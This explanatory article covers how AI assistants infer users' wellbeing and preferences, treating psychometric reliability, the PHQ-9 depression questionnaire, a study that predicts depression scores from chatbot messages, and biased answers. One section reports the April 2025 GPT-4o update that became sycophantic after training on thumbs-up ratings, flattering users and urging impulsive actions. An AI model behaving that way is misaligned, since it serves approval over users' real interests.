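# What Self-Reports Miss When AI Systems Infer User Wellbeing and Preferences

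## How AI assistants form a picture of a user's state and wishes

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude adjust their answers to the person using them. To do this well, they have to estimate how the person is and what the person wants, neither of which they can observe directly. They rely on small signals, such as a rating, a choice in a settings menu, or a tired remark at the end of a message. Most of these are self-reports, which are a person's own accounts of their state or wishes, given on a scale or in words. Psychologists have spent decades studying how self-reports go wrong, mostly on questionnaires, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI assistants. They use the term "construct" for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as depression or life satisfaction.

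### The signals

AI assistants receive some information through structured self-report, meaning answers in a format that a designer fixed beforehand, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star rating, a mood check-in, a short questionnaire, a settings choice, or a pick between two responses side by side. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when it tries out a new model on a small number of users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Google occasionally shows two responses side by side in AI Studio, its workbench for developers, and asks which one the user prefers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes style controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji; the warmth control offers "More", "Default" and "Less". Custom instructions are less structured, because users write them as free text in a settings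 field. OpenAI suggests naming a preferred tone there, such as concise or formal, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists a similar account-wide field along with project instructions and styles.

Questions about mood are more common in health and wellbeing apps than in general assistants. Apple's Health app lets users log their state of mind and take two standard questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety (Apple, *Understand and use Mental Health Assessments in the Health app*). ORCHA, which reviews health apps, lists optional assessments of depression, anxiety and stress in the chatbot app Wysa and mood check-ins in another app, happi. Researchers have also asked ChatGPT users such questions at least once. In November 2024, Phang, Lampe and colleagues offered some users an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses (*Investigating Affective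 Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

Assistants infer the rest from conversation, using both what users write and signs such as clipped messages, a late hour or a sudden loss of politeness. Stored memory lets them draw on these signals over months. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the system selects what is relevant to each response. Claude adds topics to its memory as the user chats, and Anthropic lists communication preferences and working style among the things it keeps. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states that Claude stores nothing about health or beliefs unless the user switches this on, whereas sensitive information can enter ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. If a user tells both assistants about a depression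 diagnosis, ChatGPT may therefore have a record of it a month later when Claude has none.

One growing source of information about users is data they don't report themselves. ChatGPT users in the United States can connect medical records and Apple Health data, including sleep and activity. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, this data can inform responses anywhere in the product.

These signals reach the model by two routes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that deployed systems typically personalise by placing information about the user in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation. The picture of a user is then often a few lines of prose, with no score or margin of error. The other route is training, where a company pools ratings from many people and uses them to change the model for everybody.

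Ruth, an invented user, is a schoolteacher who uses an AI assistant most days, for lesson plans and sometimes to think aloud. Every Friday it asks how her week has been, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and this Friday she taps 4. Some months ago she wrote in her custom instructions that she wants short answers.

### From a person's state to an assistant's action

Between Ruth's week and the assistant's next reply there is a chain:

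true state or wish → report → estimate → action

Error can enter at every arrow. Ruth may tap 4 because she tapped 4 last week and wants to get on with her evening. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says they often skip the choice between two responses, or pick one at random, when short of time. This is one person's complaint and doesn't show how common the habit is. But if a click didn't reflect a preference, no later processing can recover one from it.

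An accurate report can also lead to a wrong estimate. Suppose Ruth asked for short answers when she mostly wanted spellings checked. Software that treats her request as a permanent preference will also give a short answer when she is frightened and asks a long question about her mother's illness. Memory makes this mistake easy. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The inference is harmless there, but it rests on a single remark of unknown age. Device readings have a similar problem. OpenAI warns that a sleep score from a wearable may never reach ChatGPT or may be calculated differently.

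The assistant then has to decide how to act on its estimate. If it correctly concludes that Ruth is feeling low, it could ask how she is, suggest she ring a friend, soften its tone or just answer her question about fractions. Knowing her state does not settle which of these would help.

A well-documented failure at the later links came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT. Its training included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This kind of training uses reward signals to score the model's responses and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in the trial seemed to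 like it. Three days after completing the rollout, the company began to withdraw it. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, with the thumbs data probably amplifying the shift. This could happen without anyone misreporting anything. A thumbs-up can be an honest record that somebody liked an answer, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that the answer was good for them and train the model to give more answers like it.

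An assistant's inferences also affect the evidence it collects later. An assistant that always answers Ruth briefly will collect no evidence on whether she would have welcomed a longer answer.

### Three kinds of wellbeing, and preference

"State" is a loose word for the start of the chain, and "wellbeing" is hardly tighter. People use it for at least three constructs:

- momentary feeling, or how pleasant or unpleasant things are for Ruth right now;
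- an overall judgement of one's life, which she would give if asked whether, all told, her life is going well;
- symptoms of illness, such as weeks of poor sleep, low mood and loss of interest.

The three are related, but a person can easily do well on one and badly on another. Ruth can enjoy her Friday evening while believing that she chose the wrong career, and have no symptoms of depression. A man in treatment for depression can laugh at dinner and sincerely call his life a good one. Ruth's check-in question, "how has your week been", doesn't fit neatly under any of the three. The answer falls somewhere between a memory of feelings and a judgment of events, and different people will probably interpret the question differently.

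Researchers also have to choose which aspects of wellbeing to measure. Phang and colleagues narrowed "emotional well-being" to four outcomes: loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. These are sensible choices for a study of how chatbots affect people, but they omit life satisfaction and depression. If the study finds that some way of using ChatGPT is associated with better "emotional well-being", that is not direct evidence about either.

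Preference concerns what Ruth wants, and one can know that without knowing how she is. Her request for short answers is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want, usually in general terms. A cheerful woman in a hurry might make the same request, and so might a miserable one who can no longer concentrate on a long paragraph. Ruth's ratings and choices might imply a different wish from the one she wrote down. Researchers can study this kind of gap in PRISM, the dataset of stated wishes and rated responses behind the work of Kirk and colleagues. Satisfying a wish may also do nothing for wellbeing in any of the three senses. A score based on how often a system gives people what they ask for therefore measures preference satisfaction, even if it is labelled wellbeing.

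### The measurement equation

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, has a compact way to write down how a construct and an answer are related:

score = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is the person's position on the construct. Its units are arbitrary; here, a scale from 0 to 10 represents how good Ruth's week really was. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose true level is zero. The loading is how many points the expected answer rises for each extra unit of true level, so answers to a question with a loading near zero hardly depend on the construct. Error is whatever else pushed this answer up or down, such as a slip of the thumb, a sunny afternoon, or a funny message just before the question appeared.

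Give the Friday question an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.4. If Ruth's true level is 7.5, the expected answer is 1 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 4, which is what she tapped. But a true level of 5.5 gives an expected answer of 3.2, and with an error of +0.8 she taps 4 again. Or perhaps Ruth rates everything generously and her own intercept is 1.8. In that case a true level of 5.5 produces a 4 with no error whatever. (Real answers come in whole numbers, so for a five-point question the equation is an approximation.)

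The assistant sees only the rating Ruth gives. From a 4 alone, it cannot tell whether she had a good week or had a middling week and scored it higher through random error or a habit of rating generously. More data would help with random error, which tends to cancel out over many answers, but not with the habit, which pushes every answer in the same direction. If Ruth does rate generously, the average of a year of Friday ratings would be very stable but still too high.

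### Why one question is weak

Reliability is the share of variation in people's scores that is not random error. It ranges from 0, where all of the variation is random error, to 1, where none of it is.

For the Friday question, suppose users' true levels have a standard deviation of 2 (roughly, the typical distance from the average) and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. With a loading of 0.4, true differences contribute (0.4 × 2)² = 0.64 to the variance of the scores, and errors contribute 0.8² = 0.64. Reliability is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.5, which means half of the variance in users' answers is noise.

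Solving the equation for an answer of 4, with the error set to zero, puts Ruth's level at 7.5. But if the average user is at 5.5, the best simple estimate of her level is 6.5, halfway back to the average, because a high answer partly reflects a good week and partly reflects error that happened to be positive. Even that estimate will typically be off by about 1.4 points.

The standard remedy is to ask more questions. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of a score that combines n comparable items, each with reliability r:

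combined reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five items that each have reliability 0.5 have a combined reliability of 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. Combining answers increases reliability because the true part of each answer shifts the total in the same direction, while the errors partly cancel. In a sum of n answers, the variance from true differences grows with n² and the variance from errors only with n. Each added item helps less than the one before. Two items reach 0.67, three reach 0.75, and it takes nine to reach 0.90. If Ruth averaged 4 over five such questions, the estimate of her level would rise to about 7.2 and its typical error would fall to about 0.8.

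The formula assumes that the items are comparable, meaning that they measure the same construct about equally well and their errors are unrelated. If Ruth is in a hurry and taps 4 five times in a row, she has made one error five times, and the formula overestimates the reliability of her score. Asking one question on five Fridays can't replace asking five questions either, because her weeks really do differ. A highly reliable score may still measure the wrong construct, which is a problem of validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct for a stated use.

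### The PHQ-9

The depression questionnaire in Apple's Health app is the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), one of the most widely used depression screens. Researchers often use it as the benchmark for software that tries to detect low mood. It asks how often the person has had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks, matching the nine criteria for depression in the American psychiatric manual of the time. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. In the founding study, *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) gave it to 6,000 patients in American clinics. Mental health professionals who had not seen the scores also conducted diagnostic interviews with 580 of these patients by telephone.

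| PHQ-9 score | Band | Major depression (41 people) | Other depressive disorder (65) | No depressive disorder (474) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Minimal | 1 | 8 | 348 |
| 5–9 | Mild | 4 | 23 | 93 |
| 10–14 | Moderate | 8 | 17 | 23 |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 20–27 | Severe | 14 | 3 | 2 |

The PHQ-9 measures well. Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability from how closely the items move together, was 0.89 in the primary care clinics and 0.86 in the obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. Patients' scores in the clinic correlated at 0.84 with their scores from the telephone interview within 48 hours. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to those alphas gives a typical single PHQ-9 item a reliability of between 0.4 and 0.5, so the figure of 0.5 for Ruth's one question was, if anything, slightly too high.

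The usual cut-off is 10. In the founding study, it caught 36 of the 41 people with major depression (a sensitivity of 88%) and correctly ruled out 88% of everyone else (the specificity). A more recent meta-analysis put both figures at 85%, as Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*. Yet the table shows that only 36 of the 103 people who scored 10 or more had major depression. Most people in a clinic waiting room aren't depressed, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are true cases. Counting every high scorer as depressed would have put the rate of major depression in that group at 18%, when the interviews found 7%. Köse and colleagues warn that the same practice in population surveys can overstate the true rate two- to threefold. An assistant screening the general public would face the same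 problem.

A score of 10 is not a natural boundary either. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants. People with major depression averaged 13 and people without it averaged 4, but their scores overlapped a lot. The best cut-off in individual studies ranged from 3 to 18, probably in large part because many of the studies were small, with a median of 28 cases.

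The total also doesn't show which symptoms a person has. Someone can score 10 without reporting any low mood or loss of interest if they have poor sleep, exhaustion and no appetite nearly every day, and trouble concentrating on several days. Kroenke and colleagues require low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis, and they expect a clinician to first rule out physical illness, normal bereavement and a history of mania. Apple also tells users that the result is not a diagnosis.

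Ruth has never filled in a PHQ-9, and no rule converts her Friday check-in answer into a PHQ-9 score. A 4 is the second-best answer on her check-in, but on the PHQ-9, where higher scores are worse, it is the highest score in the lowest severity band. A PHQ-9 score also adds up nine answers about two weeks of symptoms, while Ruth's check-in is a single answer about five days of school.

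## Why agreement with a questionnaire does not prove an estimate valid

A company can train a model to predict people's scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from the messages they type. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. The model's predictions agreed fairly well with the questionnaire. It may measure depression, but this agreement is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

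### Evidence for validity

Validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score for a stated use, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. An estimate that is typically off by four points might be fine for comparing the averages of two groups of several thousand users, since random errors mostly cancel in an average, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an individual user should see a doctor.

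Much of the evidence comes from comparing the score with other measures:

- Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with other measures of the same construct or a closely related one. YHEC's *Construct validity* (2016) gives the example of two general health questionnaires, the EQ-5D and the SF-36, whose scores should rise and fall together.
- Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation with measures of different constructs. If a "depression" score goes up just as much when people are anxious, it may be a measure of distress in general.
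- Criterion evidence is agreement with an outside measure that people have independent reason to trust, such as the diagnosis of a clinician who hasn't seen the score.

Whether agreement with a questionnaire validates an estimate depends on what the estimate is claimed to measure. If Slingshot AI claims only to predict people's answers on the PHQ-9, then the PHQ-9 is the right criterion, and high agreement is enough to validate the claim. If it claims to measure depression, the PHQ-9 is another fallible measure of depression, and agreement with it is convergent evidence.

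Discriminant evidence is harder to find. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models score 189 interviews for depression, varying the instructions, answer format and scoring to produce 880 AI raters. Only 4% of them correlated significantly more strongly with self-reported depression than with post-traumatic stress severity. However, the depression and post-traumatic stress questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this sample, so even a perfect rater would have had trouble telling the two apart.

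Lin also found that high reliability does not establish validity. The raters' median Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, slightly above the PHQ-9's own figures in its original study, but a rater's alpha had almost no relationship with how well the rater identified people with high depression scores. A model that rates eight symptoms from one overall impression will get a high alpha whether the impression is right or wrong.

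An estimate's agreement with another measure is misleading if both come from the same information, a problem psychologists call criterion contamination. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much difference this makes. Each of their 110 participants, recruited at a university, gave a life history interview and then answered a structured diagnostic interview about depression. GPT-4 Turbo's symptom counts correlated with the interviewers' counts at 0.90 when it read the diagnostic interviews and at 0.57 when it read the life histories. Both sets of estimates correlated about equally well, at 0.53 and 0.55, with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that participants had filled in separately. So the 0.90 mostly reflected GPT-4 Turbo's ability to repeat answers participants had already given to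 the same questions.

The Ash study avoids the simplest form of this problem because users filled in the questionnaire before they talked to the chatbot. It is still unclear whether their answers described them accurately.

### From questionnaire to state

The usual argument for a model like Slingshot AI's has three steps:

1. The questionnaire tracks the person's state.
2. The model's estimate tracks the questionnaire.
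3. Therefore the model's estimate tracks the person's state.

In practice, "tracks" means "correlates with", and two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. The deduction would be sound if "tracks" meant "matches perfectly". Good Morning America retells a baseball example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees with more than 300 at-bats, those with more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to have more home runs. Yet those with more triples tended to have fewer home runs.

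Call the correlation between the model and the questionnaire *a*, and the correlation between the questionnaire and the state *b*. The correlation between the model and the state can then lie anywhere between these limits:

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and a × b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For Ash, the correlation between the model's estimates and the questionnaire (*a*) is 0.67. Nobody knows the correlation between the questionnaire and the state itself (*b*), but suppose it is 0.8. Then *a* × *b* is 0.536 and √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) is 0.445. The model's correlation with the state can be anywhere between the difference and the sum of these two numbers, or from about 0.09 to 0.98.

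*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof. It puts the model's estimate, the questionnaire score and the state on a common scale, then splits the estimate and the state each into a part that the questionnaire predicts and a leftover part. The predicted parts contribute a × b to the correlation between the estimate and the state, where a and b are the questionnaire's correlations with each of them. The rest depends on the correlation between the leftover parts, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Comparing the model with the questionnaire gives no information about that correlation.

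Suppose PHQ-9 scores reflect both how depressed people are and how readily they complain. One model could detect the tendency to complain almost perfectly and depression hardly at all. Another could measure depression almost perfectly and disagree with the questionnaire mainly where the questionnaire is wrong. Both could correlate at 0.67 with the PHQ-9, so a study that compares them only with the PHQ-9 can't show which one measures depression.

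Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level of the third. If *a* is the estimate's correlation with the PHQ-9 and *b* is the PHQ-9's correlation with the true state, the estimate is guaranteed to correlate positively with the true state only when a² + b² exceeds 1. With *a* at 0.67, *b* must be above 0.74, and it may not be. In Li and colleagues' study, the PHQ-9 correlated at only 0.58 with the interviewers' symptom counts. Treating those counts as the true state would widen the possible range for the estimate's correlation with it to between −0.22 and 0.99. This is probably too pessimistic, since the interview was also an imperfect measure, with an alpha of 0.66.

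An extra assumption can rescue the argument. If the two leftovers are uncorrelated, meaning that the model's departures from the questionnaire have nothing to do with the person's state, then the correlation is exactly a × b, or 0.54. (It isn't quite enough to say that the model's estimate carries no information about the state beyond the questionnaire. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) has counterexamples in which that is true but the relationships aren't linear, and the conclusion fails.)

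Whitehill and Ramakrishnan (2018) proved in *Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments* that the product is also the average over all the detectors that could have the same correlation with the questionnaire, if they are counted as equally likely. They call a detector of this kind "an estimator of another estimator". They also calculated the probability that such a detector would give a correlation with some third variable the wrong sign. It was around 20–30% for the accuracies and sample sizes in some recent studies of emotion, which had only 14 or 20 participants.

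The assumption of uncorrelated leftovers is plausible when the model has only the questionnaire. If it works from a note in an assistant's memory that reads "PHQ-9: moderate", its further mistakes are noise. But the assumption doesn't suit a model that reads conversations, because people may mention things the questionnaire missed. A more natural assumption is that the questionnaire and the conversation both reflect the state, with unrelated errors. In that case the model's correlation with the state is 0.67 / 0.8, or about 0.84, slightly higher than the questionnaire's 0.8.

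That seems to be the most favourable realistic reading of the Ash result, but the same person fills in the form and types the messages. Someone who plays down their troubles will probably do it in both places, and training a model to match the questionnaire rewards it for reproducing the understatement. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) raises a similar worry with a benchmark of synthetic counselling sessions that sets each simulated client's true severity. In the more severe sessions, the clients' self-reports overstated that severity, and the paper warns that models trained on self-reports may inherit this bias.

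### The Ash study

Tieleman and colleagues analysed 3,953 Ash users who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least 10 messages in their first week, with the typical user exchanging 80. The team took Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, and replaced the part that produces words with one that produces a single number. They trained it to predict PHQ-9 totals from the first week's messages of 3,111 users.

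Most of Ash's users are unwell. Their average score was 16, and only 18% scored below 10, so the model had few examples of people who were doing fine. To compensate, the team added 2,413 users who had no questionnaire score and used estimated scores for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 521 of these estimates, all below 10, and earlier versions of the team's own model produced the rest. The final system averages the predictions of two models.

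On 422 users kept out of training, the predictions missed the actual score by 3.98 points on average and correlated with it at 0.67. The AUC was 0.88, so if one picks a random user who scored 10 or more and a random user who scored below 10, the model gives the first a higher estimate 88% of the time. Predicting the average score for everybody would miss by about 5 points, so using a week of conversation reduces the error by roughly a fifth. Earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39, though people presumably discuss their mood more with a mental health chatbot than on Facebook.

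The averages hide large differences between severity bands:

| PHQ-9 band | Test users | Placed in the right band | Average error (points) | Scores contradicted in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 1 (3%) | 6.4 | 33.3% |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 31 (57%) | 3.1 | 20.6% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 46 (50%) | 3.4 | 2.8% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 54 (45%) | 3.1 | 2.4% |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 51 (40%) | 5.0 | 7.5% |

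The model correctly classified one of the 29 people in the minimal band (recall 0.03) and 51 of the 127 in the severe band (recall 0.40). It overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones. Any model built to keep its errors small will do this when its evidence is imperfect, for the same reason that the best estimate of Ruth's level after a 4 was 6.5 and not 7.5.

The size of the pull toward the mean depends on the correlation. In ordinary regression, the average prediction moves only r² of the way from the overall mean to a person's actual score, and 0.67² is 0.45. With a mean of 16, users who scored 2 would get an average prediction of 9.7, almost at the cut-off for depression. Users who scored 24 would get 19.6, just below the severe band. The team added low-scoring examples, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. The model is therefore least accurate for people who are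 well and people who are most ill, and a service that used it to find users in the worst state would miss many of them.

Tieleman and colleagues suspected that some of the error came from the questionnaire. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and PHQ-9 answers of 750 users from the training set and asked whether each conversation supported or contradicted the score. The model found a contradiction in 10.1% of cases overall and 33.3% in the minimal band. A quarter of the minimal-band users had answered zero to every item, so some of them may have answered without reading the questions.

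If the audit is right, the questionnaire is a poor standard in the same range where the model does worst, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may be correct. But errors in the questionnaire can't explain the whole failure. If a third of the 29 minimal scores in the test were wrong, about 19 would still be right, and the model placed at most one of those 19 people in the minimal band.

The audit is also weak evidence. The auditor was itself a language model, and the study doesn't compare its judgments with a clinician's. A contradiction between the questionnaire and the transcript also doesn't show which one is wrong. The questionnaire covers the two weeks before the first conversation and the transcript covers the week after it, and someone may open a mental health app on an unusually bad night.

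The study's researchers all work for Slingshot AI and hold equity in it, and they acknowledge that the company has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring. The code is proprietary and the transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The researchers do report the model's weak results in detail. A bigger problem is that everyone in the test had filled in the PHQ-9, but the model is meant to estimate scores for people who don't.

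### The same model among different people

With a cut-off of 10, the model has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64. What people who receive a positive result want to know is the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. It also depends on the base rate, *p*, the share of people who really are cases:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

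Among 1,000 people like those in the Ash test, about 800 would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The model would flag 736 of them and 72 of the other 200, so 91% of its flags would be correct. Flagging everyone would be correct 80% of the time, so the 91% is high mostly because so many Ash users score 10 or more.

Suppose a general assistant runs the same model on 1,000 ordinary users, of whom 100 would score 10 or more. It flags 92 of the 100, but also 324 of the other 900. Only 92 of its 416 flags (22%) are correct, so an assistant that asked every flagged user about depression would usually be wrong. Its negative results would be more reliable than among Ash users, with about 99% correct instead of 67%.

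This calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. Nearly three quarters of the cases in the Ash test scored 15 or more, and these are easier to detect. The model put 15% of people in the moderate band below the cut-off, compared with under 2% of those in the severe band. In the general public, a larger share of cases would be moderate, so sensitivity would probably fall. Specificity is harder to predict. The 0.64 figure comes from 83 people, most of them with mild symptoms, who had all sought out a mental health app. Ruth's requests for worksheets on fractions are very different from the conversations the team trained the model on. Models that infer depression from language can also perform differently by race.

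Two of the models Lin used as raters, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had nearly identical AUCs in their typical configurations (0.81 and 0.80), but out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral would flag 80. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so adding five points to everybody's score would leave the AUC unchanged while flagging far more people.

Adjusting the scores can correct for this overestimation, but the correction may not work on new interviews. Lin calculated each rater's average overestimate on the original interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. The median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had actually scored 10 or more. Choosing each rater's cut-off to match the known share of cases transferred better, with a median of 37% flagged.

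### The same total from different symptoms

An estimated total can also agree with the questionnaire total when the scores for individual symptoms don't. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025) analysed paragraphs in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks. The participants also filled in the PHQ-9. GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimated a score for each of the nine symptoms from the paragraphs, and two psychology experts did the same for 209 of the participants. In that smaller group, the estimated totals correlated with the self-reported totals at 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for both GPT-5 and the experts.

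For each individual symptom, however, GPT-5 agreed with self-report less than GPT-4 did. For trouble concentrating, for example, agreement was 0.33 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for GPT-4. The links between symptoms in GPT-4's estimates resembled those in the self-reports for seven of the nine symptoms, but GPT-4 linked slowed or restless movement too strongly to the other symptoms, and suicidal thoughts too weakly. In GPT-5's estimates, the links were generally weaker than in the self-reports.

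This matters most for suicidal thoughts. About 40% of participants reported them on the questionnaire, but GPT-4 gave a score above zero to only 12%. Its scores correlated with self-report at 0.75 when it found an explicit mention in the paragraph, but at 0.21 when it didn't. GPT-5's correlation without an explicit mention was 0.05. An estimated total of 14 could therefore exactly match the questionnaire total of someone whose suicidal thoughts the model had scored as zero, if it had overestimated another item.

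The models may not have caused this. The experts' scores for suicidal thoughts correlated with self-report at only 0.30, so the paragraphs probably didn't contain the information. The instructions also told the models to estimate unmentioned symptoms from the ones people mentioned, which will have affected the links between symptoms.

Asking about each symptom separately seems to help. Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Internal narratives parameterise affective states*, asked 704 people an open question about each of eight symptoms, leaving out suicidal thoughts. From the written answers, the best of their five models, Gemma 2 9B, largely reproduced the pattern of correlations between symptoms, while weaker models did not. The models still overestimated symptoms that people said they didn't have and underestimated severe ones, much as the Ash model does with totals.

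### The case for aiming at the questionnaire

A defender of Slingshot AI's approach could accept all of this and reply that there is no blood test for depression. Researchers have to check every measure of it against another imperfect one, and the PHQ-9 has a better record than most. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* summarises a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people that compared the PHQ-9 with several kinds of diagnostic interview. Against semi-structured interviews, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. Against fully structured interviews, specificity was about the same but sensitivity was only 67% to 75%.

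Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, explain that the difference lies in how the interviews work. In a semi-structured interview a clinician can ask further questions and use judgment, while in a fully structured one a lay interviewer reads a script word for word, which may make the results more consistent but less valid. The semi-structured figures are therefore probably the fairer test of the PHQ-9, and they are good enough to make the PHQ-9 a sensible target.

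A model that predicts PHQ-9 scores doesn't fully match the questionnaire's accuracy in identifying major depression. Suppose that, among people on the same side of the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, the model is equally likely to flag those with and without major depression. It would then flag 85% of people with major depression (0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.36), nearly as many as the 88% the questionnaire catches. But it would correctly rule out only 56% of everyone else, compared with 86% for the questionnaire. In clinics where 7% of patients have major depression, as in the original PHQ-9 study, about one in three people at or above the questionnaire's cut-off would have it, but only about one in eight of those the model flagged. Tieleman and colleagues point out that raising the model's cut-off would reduce false alarms, although it would also miss more cases.

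If the questionnaire and the conversation have largely separate errors, the model could do better than this. Comparing its estimates directly with diagnostic interviews would show whether it does. Li and colleagues' study comes closest to this comparison, and its result is encouraging. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates, based on life-history conversations about education, relationships and health, correlated at 0.57 with the interviewers' symptom counts, about the same as the PHQ-9's 0.58. But the study was small, and its participants came from a university. The conversations also included direct questions about sleep, appetite and mental health, which Ruth's assistant has never asked her.

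## Careless, shaded, withheld and missing answers

Any comparison with a questionnaire assumes that people filled it in, and did so attentively and honestly. Ruth makes a random error if she taps the wrong number one Friday because she is in a hurry. If she scores herself a little too high every week because she doesn't like to complain, her answers show response bias, a systematic tendency to answer in a way that does not reflect what the questionnaire is meant to measure.

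The measurement equation needs one more term to show the two separately:

score = intercept + loading × true level + bias + random error

Here the intercept is the average person's, and the bias is how far Ruth's answers sit above or below it. Averaging n answers shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √n but does not change the bias. With a random error of 0.8 points and a bias of +0.6, the random error in her average falls to 0.2 after 16 Fridays and to about 0.11 after a year, but the bias is still 0.6. With a loading of 0.4, this bias makes her weeks look 1.5 points better than they were, on the 0-to-10 scale of true levels.

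Bias can make a score look more reliable. In the earlier example, true differences and random errors each contributed 0.64 to the variance of the Friday answers, for a reliability of 0.5. Suppose users also differ in how much they shade their answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each user shades by the same amount every week. This adds 0.25 to the variance, none of it random. Reliability rises to 0.89 / 1.53, or 0.58, but the share of variance that reflects how people's weeks went falls to 0.42. A company that judged its check-in by the consistency of the answers would conclude that the check-in had improved.

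Averaging over many users removes bias only if some people shade their answers upwards and others downwards by about the same amount. If nearly everyone prefers to look cheerful, average reported wellbeing will be too high, even across a million users.

### The traces that bad answers leave

| Habit | What the person does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answering | Taps without reading; "straight-lining" means choosing the same option for every item | Identical answers, implausibly fast completion, contradictions between items |
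| Agreeing by default | Says yes whatever the question | Agreement with two opposite statements |
| Use of scale extremes | Picks the ends of the scale for moderate feelings | Mostly 1s and 5s, on unrelated topics too |
| Social desirability | Shades answers towards what looks good | Rosier answers under the person's own name than anonymously |
| Deliberate concealment | Hides something specific | Often none, unless another source contradicts the answer |

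A system that sees only a single score can't detect any of these, because every trace depends on comparing the score with something else.

A PHQ-9 total can hide straight-lining, which is giving the same answer to every item. Someone who does this will score 0, 9, 18 or 27. Only identical answers can produce 0 or 27, but 13,051 different sets of answers add up to 9, and just as many add up to 18. Among Ash users, Tieleman and colleagues found that 7.1% had answered every item identically and 1.7% had answered zero throughout. Even nine identical answers don't prove carelessness, since a person with no symptoms will honestly answer zero each time. The time a person took would help, if the software recorded it.

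Asking more questions is an obvious way to reduce random error, but it can also make people answer more carelessly. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found longer and more frequent questionnaires more burdensome and gave more careless answers.

A designer can catch people who agree by default only by including opposing statements, such as "I feel rested" and "I feel worn out". The PHQ-9 can't do this because all nine of its items are about problems. Assistants encounter the same habit when they ask leading questions. If Ruth's assistant asks, "Shall I keep my answers short from now on?", she may say yes just to get on with the lesson plan. If it asked whether she prefers short or detailed answers, she couldn't respond by simply agreeing.

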